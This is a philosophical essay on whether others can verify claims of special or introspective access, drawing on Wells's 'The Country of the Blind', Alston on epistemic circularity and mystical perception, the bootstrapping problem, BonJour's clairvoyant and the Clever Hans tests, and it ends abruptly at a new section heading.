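# Whether Others Can Check the Privileged-Access Claims of Non-Human or Unfamiliar Minds

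## What a claim of privileged access is, and why it is hard to judge

Privileged access is a way of knowing something that is open to one mind and not to others. Philosophers mostly use the phrase for people's knowledge of their own thoughts and feelings, but the same situation arises whenever someone reports a fact through a power the listener lacks, such as an unusual sense, a mystical state or a much stronger intellect. The claimant is the mind that says it has the access, and the checker is the party that lacks it and must judge the claim. Both form beliefs through faculties, such as sight, memory, reasoning or introspection (a mind's awareness of itself). The claimant need not be a typical human, or human at all. *Alien Epistemologies* (Vallverdú, 2026) discusses neurodivergent people and artificial systems together as minds with unfamiliar ways of knowing. The checker cannot use the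 claimant's faculty to check the claim, and a claimant who defends a faculty with beliefs it produced is arguing in a circle, which philosophers call epistemic circularity.

### A sighted man among the blind

H. G. Wells dramatized the difficulty in *The Country of the Blind* (1904). A landslide has sealed off a valley in the Ecuadorian Andes, and a disease has blinded the settlers' children. Fourteen generations later, their descendants have no word for seeing, but they live well. They have cleared the obstacles from every path and notched each kerb with its own mark, and they can hear a man's slightest gesture from a dozen paces away. Nunez, a mountaineer, falls into the valley and expects to rule it, because he remembers the proverb that in the country of the blind the one-eyed man is king.

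The villagers lead Nunez into a pitch-dark room, where he falls over a seated man, and they conclude that his senses have not finished forming. That evening he steps quietly off a path to show that they cannot find him, and a voice at once tells him not to trample the grass. Later, when he describes the sky, they tell him that a smooth roof of rock covers the world. He gives up on the sky and tries to show them that sight is useful. One morning he sees a man named Pedro on the path called Seventeen, still too far off to hear or smell, and predicts that Pedro will soon arrive. But Pedro turns onto another path and walks back towards the outer wall, and when Nunez later questions him to clear his own name, Pedro denies everything. Finally Nunez climbs the meadow with a villager and offers to describe everything that happens among the houses. He can report some comings and goings, but the houses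 have no windows, and he cannot see what the villagers care about, which happens inside or behind them.

After this failure he turns to violence, loses his nerve, and spends two days outside the wall without food. He crawls back and tells the villagers that the word "see" means nothing. They take this as a sign of recovery, though a starving man might well have said it whatever he believed.

The village doctor has the most interesting theory. He reasons that Nunez's eyes, which are swollen and have moving lids, must constantly irritate his brain, and that removing them will make him sane. The doctor is right that the eyes cause Nunez's strange talk. But knowing the cause doesn't tell him whether the eyes supply delusions or information, since either would make a man talk strangely to people who cannot see. Nunez agrees to the operation for the sake of the woman he loves, then on the last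 morning before it he climbs away towards the mountains.

The villagers have reason to doubt Nunez. Their picture of the world works, and he stumbles, uses words that mean nothing to them, and has failed a series of tests. Nunez is right to trust his eyes, although the village philosophers once lecture him so impressively that he almost wonders whether he is hallucinating when he fails to see the roof. The villagers' judgment prevails partly because they outnumber him. As Rustici (2024) observes in *Vision, Revision, and Aesthetic Nervousness*, the blind are the "normals" of the story, with the standing to declare the sighted man a lunatic. If one blind man had wandered into a sighted town, the townspeople would have had the same kind of advantage, and nobody would have thought to ask them for proof.

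### Claims about the world and claims about oneself

When Nunez says that Pedro is on path Seventeen, he makes a special-faculty claim, which is a claim to know facts about the shared world through a power the checker lacks. The villagers lack that power, but any of them could have checked by walking to path Seventeen and touching Pedro. Thomas Reid, in *Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), held that blind people can comprehend almost everything that sight reveals. If he was right, a blind person can at least understand nearly any report a sighted person makes, and might be able to find out another way whether it is true.

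Others can check a claim about a shared fact only with luck, because the fact may be open to everyone in principle and still be out of reach. In H. G. Wells's "The Country of the Blind", Nunez, who can see, tells the blind villagers about the sky, but they believe a roof of rock covers their valley. Nobody there can climb up and feel for the roof, so the villagers can't test his claim or their own belief, and they take the roof's smoothness on faith.

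A claim of privileged access is a claim to know one's own mental or internal states in a way others cannot. Someone who reports a headache, or an image of a childhood home, is describing something that other people cannot inspect directly. They can look for an observable sign, such as a wince or a change in the brain. But they must first establish that the sign goes with the state, and the obvious way to do that is to ask people how they feel. There may therefore be no shared fact to test the claim against, or only one that depends on other self-reports.

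A speaker can make a claim about her own experience and a claim about the outside world at the same time. Suppose a mystic says that she felt a presence, and that it told her where a lost ring is. If the ring turns up there, that is some evidence that she had an unusual source of information, but much weaker evidence of what she felt.

The letters between Bryan Magee, who could see, and the philosopher Martin Milligan, who had been blind as far back as he could remember, show how the two kinds differ. According to a Times Higher Education review of their book *On Blindness*, Magee hoped that understanding life with one sense fewer might give some idea of life with an extra one. Milligan had spent his life among sighted people and had ample evidence that sight works. But Magee wanted to know what it is like to have or lack a sense, and no amount of success in locating objects would have answered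 that.

### How privileged the access could be

The claim that each of us knows our own mind best can mean very different things. Alston (1971), in *Varieties of Privileged Access*, sorted the possibilities using the three-part analysis of knowledge: a person knows something if she believes it, she is justified in believing it, and it is true. The versions differ in how many of these conditions are guaranteed once another is met. The table lists the versions that matter most for checking such claims, applied to beliefs about one's own current mental states.

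| Version | What it rules out | What is left for a checker |
|---|---|---|
| Infallibility | A false belief about one's own state | Only the question whether the speaker is sincere |
| Indubitability | Anyone's having grounds to doubt the belief | Again only sincerity |
| Incorrigibility | Anyone else's showing that the belief is false | Grounds for doubt, but never enough to settle the matter |
| Self-warrant | An unjustified belief | Showing that the belief, though justified, is false |
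| Being right for the most part | Nothing; mistakes are merely rare | Counting mistakes wherever an independent check exists |

Sincerity is still open to question in the top rows because infallibility applies to beliefs, not statements. As C. I. Lewis noted in a passage that Alston quotes, a person who could not be wrong about her pain could still lie about it. On A. J. Ayer's account of incorrigibility, a person may be mistaken about his present thoughts and feelings, but his word about them is still "sovereign", so nobody else could be entitled to call him wrong. False reports can then exist, but no outsider can expose them.

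Alston's full list also includes omniscience, which means that none of my mental states can escape my notice. He reached 34 varieties in all, because each of six basic kinds comes in several strengths. The strength depends on whether the guarantee rests on logic, on standards for justified belief, on a mixture of those standards with laws of nature, or only on how things usually go.

Alston deliberately left the psychological inability to doubt something off his list, because it does not by itself give a person any advantage in knowing that thing. His examples are very small children, who often cannot imagine that their parents are mistaken, and religious fanatics who cannot doubt the tenets of their sect. Nobody thinks this inability puts them in a better position to know. The same point applies to mystics and to anyone else who offers the force of a conviction as evidence for it.

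The strong versions may not be true of anyone. Alston gives a counterexample: a mother keeps her daughter out of society because she fears a rival, but sincerely believes that she only wants to protect the girl. Other people have good grounds to doubt what she says about her desires, and may even be able to show that she is wrong. It is harder to dispute what people say about their sensations and passing thoughts. *Introspection, Anton's Syndrome, and Human Echolocation* reports that many philosophers accept that people misjudge the causes of their own judgements, and think themselves nicer and less biased than they are, but still make an exception for what current experience is like. Alston thought there was a substantial, though unsettled, case against infallibility even there. The argument is that knowing any particular fact requires bringing it under a general concept, and one can always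 apply a concept wrongly.

Self-warrant was the version he found most defensible. It gives each person a real advantage, since her beliefs about her own present states come with justification that nobody else's beliefs about them automatically have, and it leaves other people free to show that she has made a mistake. The weakest version needs evidence, and Alston sketched what the evidence would be. If a man says that he feels depressed, or that he is thinking about his income tax, later events tend to bear him out. Where there is an independent check, such reports almost always pass it. (Gilbert Ryle denied even this much privilege: on his view people learn their own thoughts as they learn other people's, from what they say and do.)

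A claimant who wants others to confirm her access should therefore hope that it is of a weaker kind, and a good human record proves little about non-human minds. Alston considered the objection that people just happen to be better at reporting their feelings than at describing their surroundings, and might not have been. If the objection is sound, nobody can assume that the human record applies to an animal or to a language model that describes its own states, and researchers have to collect new evidence for each kind of mind.

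### Only a doctor can tell a doctor

The problem is much older than the modern literature on the mind. In Plato's *Charmides*, Critias defines temperance as a "science of science", a knowledge of what knowledge is. Socrates asks whether someone with only that knowledge could tell a real doctor from a pretender. He argues that such an examiner could tell that the man knows something, but not what. To test the man's medical knowledge, the examiner would have to judge whether he speaks truly and acts rightly in matters of health and disease, which requires knowing medicine. So only a doctor could do it, and in general a craftsman can recognise only his fellow craftsmen.

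This is a special-faculty claim with training in place of a sense organ, and if Socrates's argument works, it seems to rule out checking altogether. The weak step is the assumption that a layman can follow neither the doctor's words nor his acts. A layman may not know whether a doctor chose the right treatment, but he can often tell whether the patient got better. That evidence is far from conclusive, since patients recover under bad doctors and die under good ones, but he can use it without knowing medicine.

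Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, traces the layperson's problem with experts to the Charmides passage and compares the layperson to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree. The juror did not see the crime, but she can still find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good each one's eyesight is. In another example, a driver resting with his eyes shut hears someone describe the passing cars. If he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold, he loses his reason to believe the descriptions.

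Both checks work because the juror and the driver already know how light, distance, obstructions and blindfolds affect sight. Nunez's judges don't. They have felt his eyes and found them strange, but they have no idea that a dark room is a poor place to test him or that he can't see through walls.

### Three questions, and what a test result is worth

The villagers also mix up three questions that a checker needs to keep separate: whether the claimant has the power at all, how reliable the power is and in what conditions, and whether this particular report is right.

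Nunez can see reliably across an open meadow in daylight, poorly in a dark room and not at all through a wall. His report that Pedro was on path Seventeen was true. His prediction that Pedro would arrive was false, but it was a guess about where a man on that path must be going, not something he saw. The villagers concluded from the false prediction that he had no power. Checkers can also make the opposite mistake and, once convinced that a claimant has a power, may accept all his reports, including guesses. A checker usually can't test the particular report she needs the claimant for. She then has to rely on how reliable he was in other reports that she could test, and hope that they are of the same sort. Nunez's record on footpaths would be some guide to his reports of distant cliffs, and a poorer one to his reports of stars.

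How much should a single result move her? The standard measure is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. To update, she multiplies her odds by it:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

In the test of the windowless houses, Nunez will almost certainly fail to say what happens indoors, whether he can see or is deluded. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, and his failure should not have changed the villagers' beliefs about whether he could see.

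Suppose the villagers had instead asked Nunez which of four paths a distant walker was on, with the walker too far away to hear or smell. If a sighted man answers correctly 95 times in 100 and a guesser 25 times in 100, a correct answer multiplies the odds that Nunez can see by 95/25, or 3.8. A villager who began at odds of 1 to 1,000 would move only to about 1 to 263, and could reasonably stay unimpressed. But ten correct answers in a row, if the trials are independent, multiply the odds by more than 600,000. A wrong answer, which a guesser is 15 times as likely to give, divides the odds by 15, so a pretender has much more to fear from the test than a sighted man. This assumes that Nunez has no ordinary way to learn the answer, which a blind test must guarantee.

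The villagers could not have worked out these ratios on their own. They needed to know that sight stops at walls to see that the houses were a worthless test, and only Nunez could have told them that. If he had told them before they set out, they could have chosen something else to ask him. An explanation given after the failure is weak evidence, since a fraud would offer one too.

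## Why no faculty can vouch for itself

Nunez never had to prove to himself that he could see. If he had tried, the obvious test would have been to look at things and note how often he saw them correctly. Sosna (2021) describes such a test in *Epistemic circularity and non-inferential justification*. Someone who doubts his perception looks at his desk, takes himself to see a coffee mug, and concludes that his perception is working. He looks at the wall, takes himself to see a clock, and concludes the same. After enough rounds, he has a perfect record and decides that his perception is reliable.

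Suppose a man tests his eyesight by looking at a mug and a clock and comparing his visual beliefs with the facts. If he learns the facts by looking, the two have to match, and he would score two out of two even if he had hallucinated both objects. A crystal ball would also pass this test if its answers were checked only against themselves.

### The petrol gauge

Jonathan Vogel made a problem for theories of knowledge out of this in 2000. His driver, Roxanne, has a petrol gauge that happens to be reliable, but she has no reason to think that it is, and no other way to learn how much fuel is in the tank. She reasons as follows:

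1. The gauge reads "full". (She can see the dial.)
2. The tank is full. (She believes this because of the gauge.)
3. So the gauge is right this time.

The next day the gauge reads "¼", and she reasons the same way. After ten days she has ten correct readings out of ten and concludes that the gauge is reliable.

Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and hardly anyone thinks that Roxanne has learned anything about her gauge. It is harder to say where she went wrong. Vogel aimed the case at reliabilism. Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* defines reliabilism as the view that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process formed it. Roxanne's eyesight is reliable, so she is justified in her belief about the dial. The gauge is reliable too, so she is justified in her belief about the tank. She gets from these beliefs to her conclusion by simple logic and a generalization from ten cases,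 so a reliabilist seems forced to count the conclusion as justified.

Her belief about the tank will match the gauge every day whether the gauge works or the needle is stuck, because she gets the belief from the needle. The likelihood ratio is therefore exactly 1 each time, and ten matches don't change her odds that the gauge works. Titelbaum calls such a procedure a no-lose investigation, meaning that it can support a claim but could never have undermined it. She could test the gauge by driving to a petrol station when it reads a quarter. If her tank holds 40 litres, the pump should put in about 30. If the tank overflows after 12, she has found out that the gauge is wrong.

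Philosophers disagree about which step to reject. David James Barnett thinks Roxanne goes wrong before she considers the gauge's reliability, because nobody should rely on a questionable source about anything. If so, she shouldn't even have believed that the tank was full. Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, defend some reasoning of this type and argue that modest restrictions on it can save reliabilism from the objection. A checker doesn't need to settle this, because Roxanne's ten matches are no use to him on either view.

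### Knowledge that comes too easily

One could try to stop Roxanne by requiring her to know that the gauge is reliable before she learns anything from it. That sounds sensible for a gauge, but if the rule covers every source, nobody can learn anything by sight until they know that sight is reliable, and they can hardly find that out without using their senses. Wright (2011) sets out the dilemma in *Frictional Coherentism*: keeping the rule prevents knowledge from getting started, but dropping it seems to allow bootstrapping. He credits the landmark statement of the problem to Stewart Cohen, who named it the problem of easy knowledge in 2002.

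Cohen also showed that the problem can arise without a long track record. He imagines shopping for a red table with his son, who worries that the table they are looking at is white with red lights shining on it. Cohen answers that the table looks red, so it is red, and if it is red then it isn't a white table under red lights. Each step seems fine, but he has dismissed the worry without looking at the lamps, and he would have said the same thing if the lamps had been red.

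This reasoning relies on closure, which says roughly that someone who knows one thing, and knows that it entails another, is in a position to know the other. Closure is hard to give up, but Titelbaum concludes that anyone who wants to avoid both scepticism and no-lose investigations has to reject either closure or externalism, the view that facts the believer may know nothing about, such as the reliability of a belief's source, can justify the belief. A mystic who says "God spoke to me, so I was not deluded" argues as Cohen does in the shop. If God did speak to her, she wasn't deluded, but a deluded person would find the argument just as good.

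### Why the senses have no petrol pump

Roxanne's circle is particular to her situation, since other people can measure fuel in other ways. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asked whether anyone can check sense perception as a whole without relying on it. Suppose you believe there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window because you see it. I can look for myself or ask a friend to look, but then one of us is relying on sight. I could set up a camera, but somebody would have to look at the photographs, or at the output of a machine that reads them.

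He also imagined a science of ecology as exact as the mechanics that let astronomers locate Neptune before they saw it. An ecologist might then calculate that a goldfinch must have been at the window. But she would have built her science on observations, and to apply it she would also have to observe that garden on that day.

Less direct arguments for the reliability of the senses run into the same difficulty. People who rely on their senses can predict and control events, and different observers mostly agree, which would be surprising if the senses were unreliable. But we have to look to find out that a prediction came true, and listen to find out that other people agree.

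Alston called a source of belief "basic" if every otherwise good argument for its reliability has to use premises drawn from that source. He thought memory, introspection and reasoning were plausibly basic, like the senses. He acknowledged that he had not ruled out every possible argument. Plantinga, in a section titled *Epistemic Circularity*, judged that Alston's fuller case about the senses came as close to conclusive as philosophers get on anything important.

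Whether checking a faculty is circular depends on what other faculties a creature has. Alston remarked in passing that beings of another sort might have some non-sensory way to find out whether there is a goldfinch at the window. Such beings could check our eyesight in a way we cannot.

### What a circular argument is good for

Alston did not think that arguments relying on a faculty to show its own reliability are worthless. Someone might list many of his perceptual beliefs, find that 97 per cent are true, and infer that his senses are reliable. The conclusion is not one of his premises, but he takes it for granted in practice by trusting his eyes when he compiles the list. Whether this spoils the argument depends on whether he must be justified in trusting his eyes before he can be justified in believing anything he sees.

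Alston held that a person is justified in believing what her senses present to her unless she has good reason to think otherwise. Laurence BonJour had argued in 1978 that she must also be justified in believing that beliefs formed in this way are generally true. Alston replied that this demand never ends. If an experience can't justify a belief without a further justified belief that such experiences are reliable, then the experience and that further belief together should need another belief that the combination is reliable, and so on. Because the justification has to stop somewhere, he saw no reason not to stop at the experience itself.

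If the senses are reliable, a circular argument can justify the belief that they are. But as Alston later admitted, this does not help someone who wants to find out whether they are reliable. The same conditional defense could be given for any faculty, so it cannot distinguish reliable faculties from unreliable ones. The argument also cannot persuade anyone who doubts the faculty, because that person will not accept the premises.

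Lynch and Silva (2016), in *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*, think the damage goes further. They imagine two women looking at a lake. Susan forms beliefs as most people do. Whenever Sally seems to see a lake, she believes that there is no lake and that she is inside a computer simulation, but she always acts as if the lake were there, so she gets by. Susan cites her track record as proof that her way of forming beliefs is reliable, then loses confidence when she realizes that Sally could cite an equally good one.

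Lynch and Silva think nobody could blame Susan for withholding the belief. But they also think a person is always blameworthy for withholding a belief she considers justified, and Susan would be doing that if the circular argument had justified her belief and she justifiably thought it had. One of these claims must be false. The conflict would disappear if circular arguments justified their conclusions only until somebody disagreed, but Lynch and Silva reject the reasons they can find for this. That again casts doubt on Alston's claim that such arguments can justify their conclusions at all.

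They also explain that persuading Sally would require common ground, because giving somebody a reason, in their sense, means offering a consideration that she can recognize as a reason by her own standards. Susan and Sally have almost no common ground about lakes. Nunez and the villagers have much more, because they all trust touch and hearing.

### Trusting what is already in use

If nobody can prove a basic faculty reliable without relying on it, people need another way to decide which ones to trust. Alston proposed one in *Perceiving God* (1991), which he summarized in *Precis of Perceiving God* (1994). It concerns "doxastic practices", which are ways of forming beliefs together with ways of assessing them, such as sense perception and memory. Alston held that it is rational to engage in any socially established practice unless we have sufficient reason to regard it as unreliable. He defended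 this partly on practical grounds, arguing that since there is no neutral way to pick out the reliable basic practices, it would be foolish to abandon the ones we have, even if we could.

Alston then applied the rule to people who believe, because of an experience, that God is comforting them, guiding them or telling them something. He meant non-sensory experiences, both overwhelming ones and a faint background sense of God's presence. Christians have formed beliefs this way for centuries, so he argued that the practice deserves the same initial trust as sight.

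Alston called considerations that cancel initial trust "overriders," and they work in two ways. If I seem to see a lake ahead, a good map that shows dry land there gives me reason to think there is no lake. If I learn that mirages are common on this road, I have reason to think that looking like a lake is a poor sign of a lake here, whether or not there is one.

Each practice has its own overriders. Alston (1986), in an article also called *Perceiving God*, described those of mainline Christianity. The community has doctrines about God's nature and purposes, and a report that contradicts them is probably false. Members can also draw on a long record of earlier experiences to judge whether a new one is likely to be genuine, given the person's character, her state at the time and the effect on her life. Suppose a nun reports that God has ordered her to starve a novice. Her sisters will reject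 the message because a good God would not send it. If another nun comes away from her visions vain and quarrelsome, they will doubt the visions whatever the messages were.

These checks sort reports by whether they agree with what the community already believes. The villagers in Wells's story also have an overrider system, in which Nunez's talk of the sky fails because it contradicts their doctrine of the rock roof.

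The rule also gives no initial credit to practices peculiar to one person. Alston wrote that "Newcomers will have to prove themselves", a line that Adams (1994) quotes with some unease in *Religious Disagreements and Doxastic Practices*. Mullen argues in *Practical Rationality and Idiosyncratic Beliefs* that it can be rational to engage in a practice that isn't socially established. Nunez's case supports Mullen's view, because his eyes work as well in the valley, where only he relies on sight, as they do at home, where everyone does. Wide use is a reason to give a practice some weight, but only where people would have noticed if it kept letting them down.

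### Is mystical perception on a par with sight?

Alston met most objections with one of two replies. One is that the critic applies a double standard. She wants independent proof that God exists before she takes any report of him seriously, but she doesn't ask for proof from outside the senses that there are trees. She says that psychology can explain mystical experience without God, but neurologists may be able to explain visual experience by what happens inside the skull, and trees can still be among its causes. (The village doctor made the same mistake about Nunez's eyes.)

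Alston's other reply addresses real differences between the practices. If I report a morel at a certain spot, and several competent people look there at once and find none, they have refuted me. Nobody can refute a report of God's presence that way. Gale (1994), in *Why Alston's Mystical Doxastic Practice Is Subjective*, denied that mystical experience could support beliefs about anything objective. As Alston (1994) presents the argument in *Reply to Commentators*, Gale required tests such as agreement among perceivers and successful prediction. Alston answered that we learned from experience that these tests suit physical objects, because they behave in regular ways. He saw no reason to expect the same of God, who might not wish to give people that much control. He called insisting on the tests anyway "epistemic imperialism", meaning judging one practice by another's standards.

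The charge of a double standard succeeds against anyone who rejects mystical perception *because* it has no non-circular proof. The reply about missing tests also succeeds, but it achieves less than it may seem to. We should expect no morel test for God's presence whether God is as Christians describe him or people are mistaken when they think they perceive him. The absence of the test is therefore no evidence against the practice, but the practice still lacks the evidence a test could have supplied.

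Sight does have that evidence, even though people gather it with their senses. A stick in water looks bent and feels straight, so the senses can disagree, and they could have disagreed constantly. Astronomers who predict an eclipse could look up and see an ordinary sun. These checks are circular if the question is whether to trust the senses at all, but unlike Roxanne's they can fail, and they rarely do. Alston called this "significant self-support", and claimed that Christian practice has its own kind, because it succeeds in guiding people towards sanctification. An outsider may well see that a woman has become kinder since her visions began. But she might have become kinder whether God spoke to her or she only believed that he did, so the change is little evidence either way.

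The existence of rival religions troubled Alston more than any other objection. Christians and members of other faiths use different overriders and reach incompatible conclusions about what God wants. Contradictions *within* a practice worried him less, since witnesses to a car accident contradict each other too. Even in the worst case, where nobody has independent grounds to prefer one practice, he said it is rational for each person to continue with her own and hope that the conflicts will be sorted out in time.

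Suppose five traditions give incompatible accounts of salvation. At most one can be right, so at least four lead their members to false beliefs on this question, even if every member has followed Alston's advice perfectly. An outsider who knew only this would have no reason to believe any particular one.

Adams, who admired the book, tried to soften the conflict. He argued that a disagreement in sense perception normally shows that someone's faculties have gone wrong, whereas two people can disagree in philosophy while both are doing it very well. He thought that ethics and religion are more like philosophy, and that people in such fields must rely on their own judgement as well as on the shared practice. He also thought that religious experience leaves most doctrine open. His own view of tables did not change when he accepted Berkeley's theory that physical objects exist only in minds. Similarly,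 people of different creeds may all be in touch with something real and describe it differently. A believer can therefore grant that another religion's practice gets something importantly right without saying which of its beliefs are true.

Alston doubted this was possible. Members of each religion use its doctrines to screen experiences, so one can hardly call their practice reliable without accepting the doctrines. Even if Adams is right, his proposal doesn't single out any belief that a checker could test.

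In response to Adams's comparison, Alston agreed that philosophy is not very reliable, given how much philosophers disagree, but that it is still rational to do it. So it can be rational to engage in a practice whose results are often false. *Practical and Epistemic Justification* criticizes this gap between practical rationality and reliability in Alston's main argument. The gap matters less to believers, who want to know whether they may continue their practice, than to outsiders, who want to know whether believers' reports are likely to be true. Alston gives believers a serious case that they may continue. He never claimed that people in general are justified in thinking mystical practices reliable, and William James had already said that mystical states have no authority over those who do not have them.

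### Norman and Truetemp

A claimant can be no better placed than an outsider to judge his own power. BonJour made this point in *Externalist Theories of Empirical Knowledge* (1980) with the example of Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects. Norman has no evidence for or against the possibility of clairvoyance, or for or against his having it. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York City, though he has no other information about where the President is. The belief is true, and it came from his clairvoyance.

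Keith Lehrer's *Theory of Knowledge* (1990) has a companion case. A surgeon secretly implants a device in Mr Truetemp's head. The device measures the temperature and causes him to have accurate thoughts about it. Truetemp is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so often, but he never consults a thermometer. He correctly believes that it is 104 degrees.

BonJour and Lehrer each deny that the man in his example knows. This is the internalist verdict, because internalists hold that a belief is justified only if the believer has something within his own perspective that makes it reasonable. Norman has only a conviction, and a baseless hunch about the President would feel just the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this idea of justification with one on which the purpose of justification is to make a belief objectively likely to be true. Norman's belief meets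 that standard, and some externalists accept that he knows where the President is.

Other externalists think that Norman has been careless. Goldman argued in *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986) that Norman should have reasoned that if he were clairvoyant, there would be signs of it. He would have had other unexplained beliefs that usually turned out to be true when he checked them by ordinary means. Since he has noticed no such signs, he should conclude that he isn't clairvoyant, and this undermines his belief.

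The internalists and Goldman give the same advice to someone who has to decide whether to trust a strange new faculty. The externalists who say that Norman knows may be right, but Norman can't use their verdict, because it depends on whether he is clairvoyant and he has no idea whether he is. Remembering his past visions won't help either if he can recall only that he was sure of them, because he would then be in the same position as Roxanne.

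### Two routes to the same fact

Norman can test his clairvoyance without relying on it by checking a newspaper. He writes down where he thinks the President is before any news reaches him, then compares his note with the next day's report. He should count only days when the President is travelling, because on other days Washington is an easy guess. Suppose a shrewd guesser would name the right state one time in ten on those days, and a clairvoyant at least nine times in ten. Each success then multiplies the odds in favour of clairvoyance by at least 9, and three in a row multiply them by at least 729. Truetemp can run a simpler test by comparing his beliefs about the temperature with a thermometer.

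These checks work because the claimant and the reporter arrive at their answers independently. If only the President's actual whereabouts connect Norman's notes with the reporter's stories, repeated agreement would be a remarkable coincidence unless both were tracking him. The checks fail without this independence. A second petrol gauge wired to the same float would agree with Roxanne's even when both were wrong, and Norman's notes would prove nothing if he had overheard the news on the radio.

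Norman still needs his eyes to read the newspaper, so the check would not persuade a sceptic who doubts the senses. But Norman and the people he wants to convince already trust their eyes, which gives them the common ground that Lynch and Silva say persuasion requires. The check lets them extend that trust to a power that only he has. Others could also check our senses in this way. If the beings that Alston imagined had a non-sensory way to detect goldfinches, they could compare their results with ours, and each side would learn something about the other's faculty.

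Mystical reports are harder to check because Alston's overriders, the grounds for rejecting a report, all come from within the religious practice, and there is no agreed independent way to tell whether God was present at a prayer. But if a vision gave someone a fact that others could confirm, such as the factors of a very large number, those others would have something to test.

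## Testing an unfamiliar sense with hidden choices

Norman could check his clairvoyance because a reporter had found out by ordinary means where the President was. A colour-blind man who meets someone claiming to see colours may have no one like that to ask. But he can make a choice in secret and see whether she can discover it with the power she claims.

### The two-ball test

Columbia University's *Zero Knowledge Proof in a Nutshell* describes a simple test of this kind. Peggy has two balls, one red and one green, that are otherwise identical. Victor, who is colour-blind, holds one in each hand and shows them to her. He puts his hands behind his back, either swaps the balls or doesn't, and shows them again. Peggy has to say whether he swapped them. This is easy if she can see the colours, but otherwise she can only guess. Her chance of guessing right n times in a row is (1/2)^n, which is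 1 in 1,024 for ten rounds and about 1 in a million for twenty.

Victor can run this test without a theory of colour. He has to choose unpredictably, which he can do by tossing a coin, remember his choice, and make sure that Peggy can learn it only by looking at the balls.

Computer scientists use games like this to introduce interactive proofs. They call a test complete if true claims pass it, and sound if false claims rarely do. If Peggy's colour vision is perfect, she will pass however many rounds Victor demands, while a guesser will almost certainly fail if there are many. But real claimants make mistakes. Someone who is right 95 per cent of the time has only a 36 per cent chance of getting 20 out of 20, so a checker who insists on a perfect score will reject most such claimants. If he lowers the pass mark to 17, a claimant that accurate passes 98 per cent of the time, and a guesser still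 passes only about once in 780 attempts.

German sceptics asked a dowser to say which of 50 electric cables were plugged in. According to ECSO's *Psi-Tests in Germany*, they required 40 correct answers and he gave 26, about what guessing would produce. A guesser would reach 40 roughly once in 84,000 tries, so the test was very sound. It was less complete, because a dowser who was right three times in four would still fail it about three times in four. But such a dowser would hardly ever score as low as 26, so the result is also evidence against this weaker ability.

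If Peggy passes, Victor should be convinced only that she can tell the balls apart. The Columbia handout goes further and concludes that he will be convinced she knows which ball is red, but she would answer every question about swaps just as well if she had learned the two colour words the wrong way round. Victor never learns which ball is red or what the difference looks like. Scientific American's *Where's Waldo?* uses the same game with a claimed tetrachromat, a person with four-colour vision, and two balls that look the same green to everybody else. The checker ends up sure that the balls differ, without learning which is "greener". He can't easily convince others, because a sceptic who watched a film of the session could say that he and the tetrachromat had staged it.

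### Luck, power and trickery

Suppose Victor initially thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Peggy can tell the balls apart with 95 per cent accuracy, and assumes that otherwise she is guessing. Each correct answer then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. Ten correct answers in a row multiply the odds by 1.9^10, or about 613, raising them from 1:999 to 613:999, a probability of about 38 per cent. Twenty in a row raise the probability to about 99.7 per cent.

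Victor has left something out. Peggy might have a friend standing behind him, or the balls might click when he swaps them, or one of them might have a scratch. Say he gives 1 chance in 100 to some hidden trick that would produce the same successes. His beliefs now develop differently:

| | Power | Trick | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.1% | 1% | 98.9% |
| After 10 successes | 7.9% | 79.3% | 12.8% |
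| After 20 successes | 9.1% | 90.9% | 0.02% |

The successes rule out luck, but they don't help distinguish the power from the trick. The trick was ten times as probable as the power at the start, and it still is after a thousand rounds.

To get any further, Victor has to change the test. He could turn out the lights, which should reduce Peggy to guessing if she relies on colour but make no difference if she is listening for the click. He could use a new pair of balls in each round, so that she can't recognise one by a scratch. He should also have other colour-blind people take the test in Peggy's place. If they pass too, there must be an ordinary cue. Suppose these precautions would defeat 999 of every 1,000 tricks he can imagine. The prior probability of a trick that survives them is then 1 in 100,000, and twenty successes under the new conditions make it nearly 99 per cent probable that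 Peggy has the power.

"Trick" is a slightly unfair word for some of this, because someone can give an ordinary cue, and the claimant can pick it up, without either of them knowing.

### The horse that watched his questioners

In 1904 crowds in Berlin came to see Hans, a horse that seemed to read, spell, do arithmetic and recognise musical notes. He answered by tapping a hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, had taught him with school equipment and fully believed his abilities were real.

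In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst described how he and his colleagues tested whether the horse could answer questions when nobody present knew the answer. Pfungst held up cards with numerals on them so that only Hans could see them, and asked him to tap the number. Hans was right in 8 per cent of 49 trials, compared with 98 per cent of 42 when the questioner knew the number. For arithmetic, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another. Neither man knew the other's number, so only Hans could have known the sum. He got 3 out of 31 right, compared with 29 out of 31 when the questioners knew the answer.

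Hans therefore needed somebody present who knew the answer, and Pfungst ran a separate experiment to find out how he was getting it. With large blinders on, Hans was right in 2 of the 35 trials in which he certainly couldn't see the questioner, and in 89 per cent of the 56 in which he could. He wore the blinders in both sets of trials, so their discomfort doesn't explain his errors.

In another 11 trials, Hans strained so hard to see the questioner that Pfungst couldn't tell whether he had succeeded, so Pfungst counted those trials separately. In an earlier series with smaller blinders, 39 of the 108 trials were doubtful in this way, and Hans got 72 per cent of them right. Von Osten counted doubtful trials as ones in which Hans couldn't see, which made Hans appear to be right about half the time without seeing anybody. One could easily have concluded from this that he didn't need visual signals.

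The signal was a head movement. People who asked Hans a question leaned forward a little to watch his hoof, and he started tapping. When Hans reached the right number, they jerked their heads slightly upwards, and he stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements deliberately. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4 and stayed bent until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14 times.

Another hundred correct answers in public would have proved nothing more about Hans's arithmetic. Tests with a few dozen cards turned away from the audience settled the question. They also revealed an ability nobody had claimed for him, which was reacting to movements so small that people who didn't know what to look for never noticed them, even when they watched Pfungst closely.

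### Dowsers in a barn

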